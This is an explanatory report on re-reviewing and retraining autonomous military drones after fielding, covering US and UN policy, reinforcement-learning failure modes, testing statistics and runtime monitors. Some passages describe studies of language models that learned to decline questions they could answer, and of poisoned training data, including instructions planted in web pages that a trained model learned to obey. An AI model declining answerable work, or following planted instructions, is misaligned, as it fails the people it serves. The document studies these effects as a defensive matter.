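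Weapons that learn after fielding are harder to review. If a weapon adjusts its weights during every flight, it is no longer the version that a lawyer approved once the first flight is over. The military could freeze the weights and review each new version before use. Or it could let the weapon learn within fixed limits that the lawyer has approved, but someone would then have to show that every version within those limits would be lawful to use. This could be very difficult for a large network.

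The GGE on LAWS draft takes a middle position. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters. If the term means things like search area, duration and types of target, a weapon in flight could still learn new ways to recognise a truck. That could affect what it attacks as much as a larger search area would.

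The UK, which is a party to the protocol, also has a broader policy on military AI. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, applies to AI throughout British defence and throughout a system's life. It requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The US directive applies only to armed systems and names the officials who must approve certain weapons. If the invented fleet carried only cameras, JSP 936 would still cover a retrained perception model, but Directive 3000.09 would not. Mistakes by an unarmed aircraft can still cause deaths, for example if it marks a bus as a target for a crewed jet.

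New international rules are not close. The expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations record, that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The convention's review conference met in Geneva for a week that November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

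Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". For at least two more years, governments will probably decide for themselves when a changed weapon needs another legal review.

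### The order to rewrite the US directive

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 is presumably still in force. No replacement was public by early December, three months after the deadline in the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026. The memorandum cancelled an earlier presidential memorandum on AI and national security, but it did not cancel or suspend the directive. It also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, so some new guidance may exist that is not public.

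The administration argues that earlier governments slowed the military's adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military too dependent on single suppliers, while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also expects AI to protect American troops and reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more precise. The updated directive is meant to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

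Other parts of the memorandum require AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. Read literally, that is a demanding standard for a changed weapon, because testers would have to test it outside the conditions listed in its approval. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to propose standard test methods, including methods for AI systems already in use.

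Outside experts disagree about whether the memorandum amounts to deregulation. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, says in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it does not. The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does not mention the re-approval clause, and neither view settles what will happen to it.

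Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might respond by restricting American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego also doubted that 90 days left enough time for analysis and asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and how it would protect civilians in host countries.

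The letter's warning about manipulation is its most useful part for software updates. If the enemy arranges vehicles for the fleet's cameras to photograph, and developers retrain the model on those pictures, a rushed update could introduce the mistake the enemy wants. Gallego wrote the letter before any new text existed, so its warnings about what a bad revision could do may not apply to this one.

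Outsiders also lack the evidence to judge whether the current review is too slow. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons go through the process. Without figures on how many weapons have gone through senior review, how long each review took, and how often officials demanded changes, the administration cannot show publicly that the review causes serious delays, nor can the review's defenders show that it catches dangerous weapons.

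The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require ways for operators to supervise a weapon and end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help reviewers compare a modified weapon with the approved one. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives fewer details.

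If Congress made the review a legal requirement, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, because the board can waive only non-statutory rules. But laws are harder to correct. If Congress copied the five respects into law, for example, it would also copy the gap that lets a weapon's error rate rise without a new review. Congress could avoid this by requiring re-approval in law and letting the Pentagon define the detailed tests.

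*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. It may include a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers under any successor to the directive.

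Congress receives the notice after the waiver, when the weapon may already be in use. A bigger gap is that this law requires notice only of waivers. If programme staff decide that a modified weapon does not "substantially differ", or that it belongs to an exempt class, they need no waiver and the law does not require them to tell Congress. It would also require no notice if a new directive removed the re-approval clause, since there would be nothing to waive. Requiring a short notice of each decision that a modified autonomous weapon needs no new review would close much of this gap.

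### Approving updates instead of weapons

Under the current rule, officials approve a weapon once and review it again if it changes substantially. An alternative is to require approval for each update. This would end arguments about what "substantially" means and prevent ten small updates from adding up to a large change that no one approved.

Senior officials could not review every update themselves. If 20 fleets each had an update every two weeks, the officials would have to consider 520 a year, or ten a week. They would probably start to approve them without much thought, as tired operators do with target proposals. They would have to delegate most approvals to an official closer to the programme, who may also be under more pressure to say yes.

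A more practical approach is for senior officials to approve a range of future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. For the launcher-hunting version, they might allow developers to retrain the perception model to recognize new decoys, provided that the weapon still attacks the same types of launcher in the same region and makes no more mistakes than the approved version. A lower-ranking official could then approve each update within that range. Changes outside it, such as adding radars as targets, would go back to the senior officials.

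The US Food and Drug Administration already uses this approach for medical devices. It can authorise a plan for future software changes along with the device, and the maker then needs no new application for changes that follow the plan. Makers of medical devices do not usually face an opponent who studies the device to defeat it. Military plans would therefore need an expiry date, after which officials would have to check whether the listed countermeasures still matched the enemy's.

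Another proposal is that the authority to use a weapon should lapse whenever the system changes, until new evidence covers the new version. Srivastava's rule for repeated near misses is similar, since it stops the system until a retest. At present, someone has to notice that a modified weapon differs substantially and argue for a review. If authority lapsed by default, the developers would instead have to show that their evidence still applied.

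Deciding how much new evidence to require is difficult. At 12 sorties a week, the hypothetical fleet would need about 25 weeks to fly the 299 failure-free sorties that would show a failure rate below 1%. If every update invalidated all earlier evidence, and only real flights counted, a fleet updated monthly would never regain its authority.

Some of the old evidence can carry over, though. A new version can add failures only in situations where it behaves differently from the old one, so

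new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of situations where the two versions differ.

If the old version fails less than 1% of the time and an update changes its behaviour in 2% of situations, the new version fails less than 3% of the time, even if it fails in every changed situation. Testers can lower this limit by testing the changed situations. If they try 59 of them at random and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the update adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that a whole system fails less than 0.1% of the time would take 2,995 trials without a failure.

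This shortcut works only if the recorded situations resemble those the weapon will meet. A weapon with a new policy may fly different routes and meet different defences. Changes in enemy methods also make the old evidence less relevant, even if the software stays the same, so authority should also lapse after a set time or a major change in those methods. A rule that applied only to updates would make the problem with decoys worse, because a team could keep its authority by leaving a known fault in place.

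A strict rule that approval lapses when its evidence no longer applies could be dangerous in combat. Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy that fools the launcher-hunting version. The old evidence no longer covers the current software, and no one has finished testing the update. The commander would then have no authorised version, so the enemy could ground the fleet with a few cheap decoys.

One solution is to let only part of the authority lapse. Until tests cover the retrained model, the launcher-hunting version could lose permission to attack by itself but keep flying with an operator who selects each target. It would still supply reconnaissance pictures, and the operator could spot a decoy before a missile was wasted on it. This arrangement would fail wherever jamming cut the link to the operator, so commanders would need to know before a battle which missions they could still fly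 without the autonomous mode.

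## How learning from losses can make behaviour worse

Engineers who retrain a policy after a run of losses start with records of what each aircraft observed on a sortie, what it did at each step and how the sortie ended. They score the outcomes, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights, θ, in many small steps:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> + α × (the direction that most increases the average score)

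The number α sets the size of each step.

The engineers can add the new threat to their simulator and train the network there, or they can use offline reinforcement learning, which trains it on the stored records without new flights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses drones to explain the appeal of the offline method, since a drone cannot keep hitting obstacles to learn.

Ukraine already trains military models on war records. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds millions of images from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says systems trained on the data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Those models recognise objects, which is easier to teach from records than manoeuvring because labelling a picture "tank" is much simpler than identifying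 which of a hundred turns led to a shootdown.

Leaving a model alone is also risky, because its performance can drift as the conflict changes. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of soldiers changing uniforms. But retraining can leave the fleet worse off than before.

### Fitting the last failure and forgetting older skills

The average score in the formula covers only the situations in the training batch. If every record in the batch involves a new enemy radar, the algorithm will change any weight when doing so helps against that radar, even if the same weight also controls how aircraft respond to older radars. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

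Suppose a fleet's aircraft have learned to drop behind hills when an older radar tracks them. A new radar stands on high ground and can detect aircraft in the valleys, so against it they should climb and turn away. Over 60 sorties, the fleet loses eight aircraft in the 20 sorties that meet the new radar and one in the 40 that meet older radars. After retraining on the new radar alone, the aircraft climb whenever any radar tracks them. The loss rate against the new radar falls from 40% to 5%, but the rate against older radars rises from 2.5% to 30%. The fleet would now lose 13 aircraft over the same 60 sorties instead of nine.

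Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this effect with simulated cars. They trained three algorithms to park in four kinds of space, one after another, changing only the angle of the spaces. Two of the algorithms lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after training moved to spaces at 25 degrees. The third, which stored its last million steps of experience and continued to train on them, kept the skill until new data began to replace the old, and then lost it too. When the researchers instead mixed all four tasks at random throughout training, each algorithm did about as well as when it learned each task separately.

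The obvious remedy is to mix the old records and simulated threats into every retraining. Nolle and colleagues caution that this requires developers to know the future tasks in advance. That requirement matters less for the fleet, because its engineers only need to know which older threats the aircraft must still survive.

Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In the parking experiment this helped only a little, improving the average change in performance on earlier tasks from −0.90 to −0.76 at best, where −1 would be close to total loss.

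Engineers can also limit how far the new policy's choices move from the old one's. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this distance predicted how much a model forgot. In its tests on language models and simulated robots, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained on example answers, because they stayed closer to the original model. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training collapsed once researchers removed such a limit. But if the fleet needs to respond to the new radar very differently than before, a tight limit will prevent the policy from learning to do so.

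Updates can be dangerous when they make the aircraft forget a skill they still need, although some forgetting is useful when a threat has disappeared for good. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, found that existing self-updating robots have no explicit rule against updates that remove a safety-critical skill, so developers have to rely on regression tests to catch the loss.

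### Avoiding losses by avoiding the mission

The score that decided between the fleet's two routes past the radar was the mission's value minus a penalty for the risk of losing the aircraft:

score = *V* − *L* × *p*

Here *V* is the average value of the pictures, *L* is the penalty for a lost aircraft and *p* is the probability of a loss. The table adds a third option, turning back early.

| Action | *V* | *p* | Score if *L* = 10 | Score if *L* = 20 | Score if *L* = 120 |
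|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the close route | 10 | 40% | 6 | 2 | −38 |
| Fly the distant route | 5 | 5% | 4.5 | 4 | −1 |
| Turn back early | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A route is worth flying only if the penalty *L* is less than *V*/*p*, which is 25 for the close route and 100 for the distant one. A penalty of 120 exceeds both limits, so the best action is to turn back every time.

A commander who has just lost nine aircraft might well ask for a penalty that large. The retrained fleet would then lose no aircraft, but it would also take no photographs. With no losses, it would still pass Wald's test after 21 sorties. Planners therefore need to track completed missions as well as losses.

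A reasonable penalty can also become excessive without anyone changing it. If *L* is 50, the distant route scores 2.5. If better enemy missiles raise the loss rate on that route to 15%, the score falls to −2.5, and the aircraft learns to turn back in the next round of training.

Training can make a system just as timid even when the formula favours flying. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated agent to cross an island to a goal, with a heavy penalty for stepping into water. Early penalties led the agent to rate almost every position as dangerous, so it shuttled between two or three squares near the start. It learned to reach the goal when the researchers also gave it its distance from the water, so the task was not too hard. In a separate test, a robot hand learned not to move when the researchers set a very strict limit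 on how often it could drop a pen. *Trajectory First* (2025) similarly reports that a robot meant to press a button stopped touching it after researchers greatly increased the penalty for collisions.

The most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave a model one point for a correct answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one and gave zero for declining to answer. Answering scores better on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or 80% if λ is 4. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points on average.

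In an experiment by Che and colleagues, a model's median probability of answering questions it was good at fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. Training on hard questions had led it to decline the easy ones as well, because the same internal signal controlled whether it answered either kind. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A larger model showed the same drop and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

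This result may not carry over to aircraft, because the researchers tested language models and chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse. But a fleet retrained mainly on its most dangerous sorties could meet those conditions too. The average score would then misleadingly suggest progress, because it would rise from below zero towards zero as the aircraft stopped flying their missions.

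Che and colleagues avoided the collapse by making the model answer every question and state its confidence. They applied the threshold for declining only after training. For the fleet, developers could train a network to estimate the risk of loss on each route and let the commander set the highest acceptable risk. The commander could then change that limit in minutes, without retraining the network.

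Survival can still be a sensible goal for a single manoeuvre. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an escape policy for simulated fighters solely to stay alive and within the battle area. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises its "engage" policy 5 points for crashing or being shot down and rewards it for getting behind the enemy. A higher-level policy chooses whether to engage, attack or defend. If its own penalty for losses were too large, it could defend every time.

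A badly chosen reward can also make a weapon too aggressive. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire and begins to attack building sites and fireworks.

### Records that the enemy has shaped

The enemy has much control over what the fleet's aircraft see and which of them return, and it can use this control to make the policy learn bad behaviour.

Suppose the enemy hides a missile battery beside a valley and orders it to hold fire for three weeks, giving up a few early kills for a chance to attack the whole fleet later. The fleet's records then show 30 flights through the valley and no losses. If the danger were constant, this would be good evidence of a loss rate below 10%. A policy retrained on these records sends every aircraft through the valley, and the battery opens fire.

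*WAPP* (2026) describes the same weakness in web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, where anyone who can send traffic can influence the rules. It proposes filtering out untrusted observations before the firewall learns from them. The fleet can't easily do the same, because its engineers most need to learn from the flights that meet the enemy, and those are the flights the enemy can influence.

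Tampering with a small share of the training data may be enough to make behaviour much worse. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of simulated agents for rare sequences of actions and altered them slightly to look like common ones. Changing 1% of the data cut an agent's performance by as much as 90%, and existing detection methods could miss the changes. An equivalent attack on the fleet's records would disguise the few examples of an emergency turn as ordinary straight flight.

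That attacker could edit the stored data, but an enemy in the field can usually affect it only through what the aircraft observe. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested a situation closer to the enemy's, using software agents. Attackers planted instructions in the tools and web pages where a strong model was collecting examples to train a weaker one. The weaker model learned to obey those instructions but also completed more of its ordinary tasks than a model trained on clean data, so a higher score is weak evidence that the records are sound.

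Methods for detecting poisoned data are also immature. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object recognition, found most published methods unsuitable for military use. Bad data could also spread through shared platforms such as Avengers, which opened to British drone companies in September 2026, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). If Russian decoys had fooled the people who labelled some of its images, several countries' models could learn the same mistake.

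The fleet's engineers could hold back some records from training and compare what the old and new policies would do in the situations they describe. If the new policy sent nearly every aircraft through one valley, an intelligence officer could ask why the enemy had left it undefended.

### Learning only from the aircraft that came back

Missing logs make a failure hard to diagnose and also distort what a policy learns. With a penalty of 20 for losing an aircraft, the close route scores 2 on average and the distant route 4. If the engineers train only on records from aircraft that returned, no record includes the penalty. The close route then appears to score 10 and the distant route 5, so the policy learns to fly close to the radar.

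*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a subtler form of this error in a method that learns where each action tends to lead. The method uses the part of every run before a failure, but gives each run the same total weight. A run in which a robot reaches its goal and falls ten steps later therefore counts as much as one in which it stays upright for 500 steps.

The researchers corrected this with a quantity they call survival mass, which for a single run is

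*Z* = 1 − γ<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of steps before the failure and γ, set at 0.99, makes later steps count for less. *Z* is about 0.10 for a run of ten steps and 0.99 for a run of 500, so equal weighting exaggerates the short run roughly tenfold. Li and colleagues multiplied each run's weight by its *Z* and lowered the scores of actions that tended to lead to early failure. In 12 simulated robot tasks, the corrected method spent at least about as much time at the goal as the original, and clearly more in nine.

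The only extra information the correction needs is whether each run ended in failure, which the fleet has for every sortie. Identifying which action to blame is harder. Engineers need at least the aircraft's last known position and manoeuvre. If they have neither, they can lower the score of the mission but not of any particular turn.

Adding losses to the same training data as successes may not be enough to improve a control policy. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) separates the two because successful runs show a robot what to do and collisions do not. According to the paper, treating them alike can make the robot too cautious or less safe.

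### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Before flying a retrained policy, engineers can estimate how it would have performed by reweighting the old policy's records, which is called off-policy evaluation. A record counts for more the likelier the new policy is to take the recorded action, compared with the old policy.

Suppose the old policy took the valley half the time and the new one would take it 90% of the time. Each valley flight in the records then counts 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times, and each other flight counts 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 times. For sorties with many decisions, engineers multiply the ratios together. With *n* records, the importance-sampling estimate is

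estimated score = (1/*n*) × Σ *w<sub>i</sub>G<sub>i</sub>*

*w<sub>i</sub>* = ∏<sub>*t*</sub> π<sub>new</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *o<sub>t</sub>*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *o<sub>t</sub>*)

where *G<sub>i</sub>* is the score of record *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *o<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that a policy takes action *a<sub>t</sub>* after observing *o<sub>t</sub>*. The chances of being detected or hit do not appear in the formula. They cancel out, but only if they are the same for both policies.

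The weights quickly become extreme. If the new policy raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.9 at each of ten steps, a run that takes the action every time has a weight of 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357. Such runs make up only one in 1,024 of the old records, but would make up 35% of sorties under the new policy.

With 60 records, there is a 94% chance that none of them contains such a run, in which case the estimate leaves out more than a third of what the new policy would do. If one record does contain it, that record adds about six times its own score to the estimate. By a standard measure, 1,024 old records are about as useful here as seven flights with the new policy. Zhou and colleagues show that the largest possible weight grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method works best for small changes and short sequences of decisions.

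The records also contain no information about actions that the old policy never tried. If the fleet's aircraft never flew over a certain ridge, π<sub>old</sub> is zero for that action and there is no record to reweight. A training algorithm may still estimate the action's value, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) warns that estimates for untried actions can be arbitrarily high because no data contradict them. Training favours the actions with the highest estimated values, so it tends to select the largest overestimates. The retrained fleet might fly over the ridge because, without any data from there, the algorithm overestimated the value of doing so.

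### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods that change a policy only where the records support the change. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the aim as a guarantee:

Pr(ρ(π<sub>new</sub>, *M*) ≥ ρ(π<sub>old</sub>, *M*) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is a policy's average score, *M* is the real environment, ζ is the largest acceptable drop in that score and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. If ζ is half a point and δ is 5%, engineers can be 95% confident that the new policy's average score is at most half a point below the old one's, but the new policy may be no better.

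A common version counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the old one did. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the fleet has 400 records of being tracked by an older radar. The aircraft descended in 240 of them, turned back in 120 and climbed in 40, in line with the old policy's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The new policy must still climb 10% of the time, however good the results of those 40 flights look. It assigns the other 90% to either descending or turning back, whichever scored better.

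A real threshold would probably be much higher. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains how to calculate it from ζ and δ. Galesloot and colleagues say that a tight guarantee requires a prohibitively large amount of data.

The method also assumes that the old policy is safe, since it falls back on that policy whenever data are scarce. After a run of losses this is a poor assumption. The fleet has few records of the new radar, so it would keep the behaviour that is getting its aircraft shot down. Galesloot and colleagues partly address this with a shield, which rules out actions whose worst plausible risk is too high. In most of their tests on four simulated problems, the shield improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce. But to use it, engineers must already know which situations are unsafe and which events can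 follow each action.

The most serious problem for a military user is that *M* has to stay the same. The guarantee compares the two policies in the environment that produced the records, which includes the enemy's behaviour. When the enemy brings in a new radar or moves a missile battery, the 95% guarantee no longer applies to the next sortie, however many records the engineers have.

Engineers could discard the records from before each change in the enemy's methods, but then they might never have enough to revise the policy. If the fleet flies 12 sorties a week and the enemy changes its methods every four weeks, each period provides records from only 48 sorties. If a situation comes up once per sortie, no action in it can pass a threshold of 50, so the policy never changes. With 16 weeks between changes, the fleet would collect records from 192 sorties, enough to revise its most common choices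 but probably not its response to a rare threat.

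## Testing a changed policy before it returns to use

Guarantees based on old records don't cover an enemy who has since changed methods, so engineers also have to test the finished software. Directive 3000.09 sets the minimum for US weapons. After a change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, look for new operating states, and use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. These rules apply after a weapon's initial operational testing, the first realistic trials with military users.

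The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix shows which states can follow each state. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Under the directive, the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) decides how extensive this testing must be. Liang describes a proposed budget cut to the director's office.

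### A matrix with four states

Suppose an armed aircraft in the invented fleet has four operating states. It can search for vehicles, track one, attack it or return to base. In the table, a 1 means the software lets the aircraft switch directly from the state on the left to the state at the top.

| From | Search | Track | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Track | 1 | – | 1 (if the operator has selected the target) | 1 |
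| Attack | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The bottom row contains only zeros, so an aircraft that has started for home can't attack anything. Developers then write an update that lets returning aircraft follow interesting vehicles, which changes the zero between "return" and "track" to a 1. The update adds no states, and testers have already examined all four, but an aircraft can now go from returning to tracking to attacking. If its software still stores a target that the operator selected an hour earlier, it might attack on the way home, when the operator thinks the mission is over. Testing each state separately could easily miss this.

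Adding a state creates more work for testers. If the new state makes the aircraft circle and wait whenever it loses its data link, they have to examine that behavior and up to eight new transitions, four into the state and four out of it. Real systems can have far more states. Ten yes-or-no facts about an aircraft's status give 1,024 possible states and more than a million possible transitions.

The matrix also omits how often each transition happens. A retrained network that turns back on 60% of sorties instead of 5% uses a transition the software already allowed. An overcautious policy could therefore pass a matrix check, so testers need to compare frequencies too.

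### Regression tests for written rules and trained models

A regression test repeats an earlier test to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. These tests work well for hand-written rules. If programmers shorten the fleet's reaction time to a tracking radar from five seconds to three, they can find every part of the program that uses the timer and test each one just below and just above the new limit. A few tests can then cover many situations, because the code handles them all the same way.

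A trained network has no written limits for testers to check. Retraining can change all its weights, and a correct response in one situation is weaker evidence that the network will respond correctly in a slightly different one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, not to the method that produced it.

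Regression tests also become less informative when developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose developers retrain a network 20 times and run each version through the same 100 recorded situations. If every version has a true failure rate of 3%, and failures are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one version passes all 100 by luck.

The manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must include conditions that are absent from the training data, and it should grow over time. Test plans must also explain when developers retrain a model and which regression tests follow.

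However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon considered test procedures for it too immature. In the invented fleet, the manual would cover the perception model, which learned from labelled pictures, but not the policy that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres, which learned from scores in a simulator. The policy's testers would still have to meet the directive's general requirements, but with less detailed guidance.

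The F-35, a crewed fighter, shows how difficult regression testing can be even for a programme that does not depend on a trained control policy. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, an entry in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reports that developers planned three iterations of software version 30R08 and needed at least 13. In the year to September 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about it, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the test office took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The two previous versions each took 13 months to get from their first test flight to the field, while 30R08 had taken more than 45 months and was still not ready.

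### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Regression tests can find known faults, but they don't show that unintended engagements are rare. If each trial has a chance *p* of ending in one, the chance of *n* independent trials without any is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The earlier figure of 2,995 trials, for showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, is the number that a weapon with exactly that rate would get through only 5% of the time:

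0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The number of trials needed is about 3/*p* if no unintended engagement happens during the tests. It rises to about 4,740 if one happens and about 6,300 if two happen.

A weapon that meets the standard can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate allowed, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a true error rate of about 1 in 13,400.

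The standard itself may be too lenient. Twenty fleets that each flew 12 armed sorties a week would fly 1,000 in about four weeks, so a rate of 1 unintended engagement per 1,000 sorties would mean about one a month.

A sortie counts as a trial only if the weapon has a realistic chance to make a mistake. A flight over an empty desert is weak evidence that the fleet can tell a bus from a military truck. Testers have to include buses, decoys and poor light in roughly the proportions the fleet will meet, or test each condition separately.

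After a small update, testers can save work by concentrating on situations where the old and new versions behave differently. They usually need a simulator to find those situations.

### What simulation can supply

If a computer takes one minute to simulate a sortie, 50 computers can run 3,000 sorties in an hour. Simulation also lets testers try conditions that are too dangerous, expensive or secret to create outdoors. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly simulated F-35s against dense enemy defences, which DOT&E says made an adequate test of the aircraft possible.

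*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that how much of this evidence carries over to real flights depends on how closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match the real ones. A mismatch can be as simple as a difference in data rates. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small aircraft in simulation to intercept drones. The policy received flight data 40 to 50 times a second in training, but only 10 to 20 times a second in early real flights. Matching the two rates was important to making the policy work. The aircraft then passed through a stationary virtual target, which existed only in software, in five of six attempts, and came within the required three metres of a moving one in four of eight.

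Running more simulated flights would not have exposed this problem, because the simulator's data always arrived on time. The simulation also missed some of the aircraft's behaviour because each simulated flight ended at interception. The real aircraft flew on past the virtual target and then manoeuvred sharply to get it back in view.

The effect of such gaps can be written as a limit:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of real situations that the simulator gets wrong

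If the simulator gets 1% of situations wrong, even a million simulated sorties without a failure cannot show that the real failure rate is below 1%.

The enemy is probably the hardest part to simulate, because engineers can include only what they know or guess about its radars and tactics. A useful check is whether the simulator reproduces the original failure. If the old policy lost 40% of the aircraft that the new radar tracked on real missions but loses only 10% of them in simulation, a good simulated result for the new policy is weak evidence that it will reduce real losses.

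Engineers also have to keep the simulator up to date. Work to add the 30R08 version of the F-35 to the Joint Simulation Environment began in August 2024, and DOT&E expected formal accreditation for operational testing more than two years later, in early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A team that updates a drone every month would need to run the drone's own software in the simulator instead of building a new model of it each time.

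### Runtime assurance, step by step

Even good tests leave some situations untried, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends also protecting the system while it runs. Runtime assurance provides this protection with a simple, verified monitor that overrides a complex controller when the system nears a safety limit. In the classic version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller.

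Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a smoother version that they tested on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The system, called Guardrails, repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The pilot or an AI policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now. For this aircraft, the manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn.
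3. The monitor finds the smallest margin between the predicted path and any limit, such as a minimum altitude, and checks that the aircraft could finish the turn.
4. If the margin is large, the proposed command goes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes in more of the backup command.

The mixture is

command = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × backup command

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. When the aircraft moves away from the limit, λ falls and the pilot or policy regains full control.

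During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The system completed all 14 test points, but measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. No AI policy was flying, so the tests did not show how the monitor would perform with a trained network whose commands changed faster or more erratically than a person's.

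The monitor and backup manoeuvre help testers most when developers change the policy. If both of these and the aircraft stay the same, testers don't have to show again that no policy command can take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. They still have to test whether the new policy completes its missions and measure how often the monitor intervenes, because a policy that triggers it on every flight may be safe but useless. The limits can also be wrong for combat, for example if an aircraft has to drop below its minimum altitude to escape a missile.

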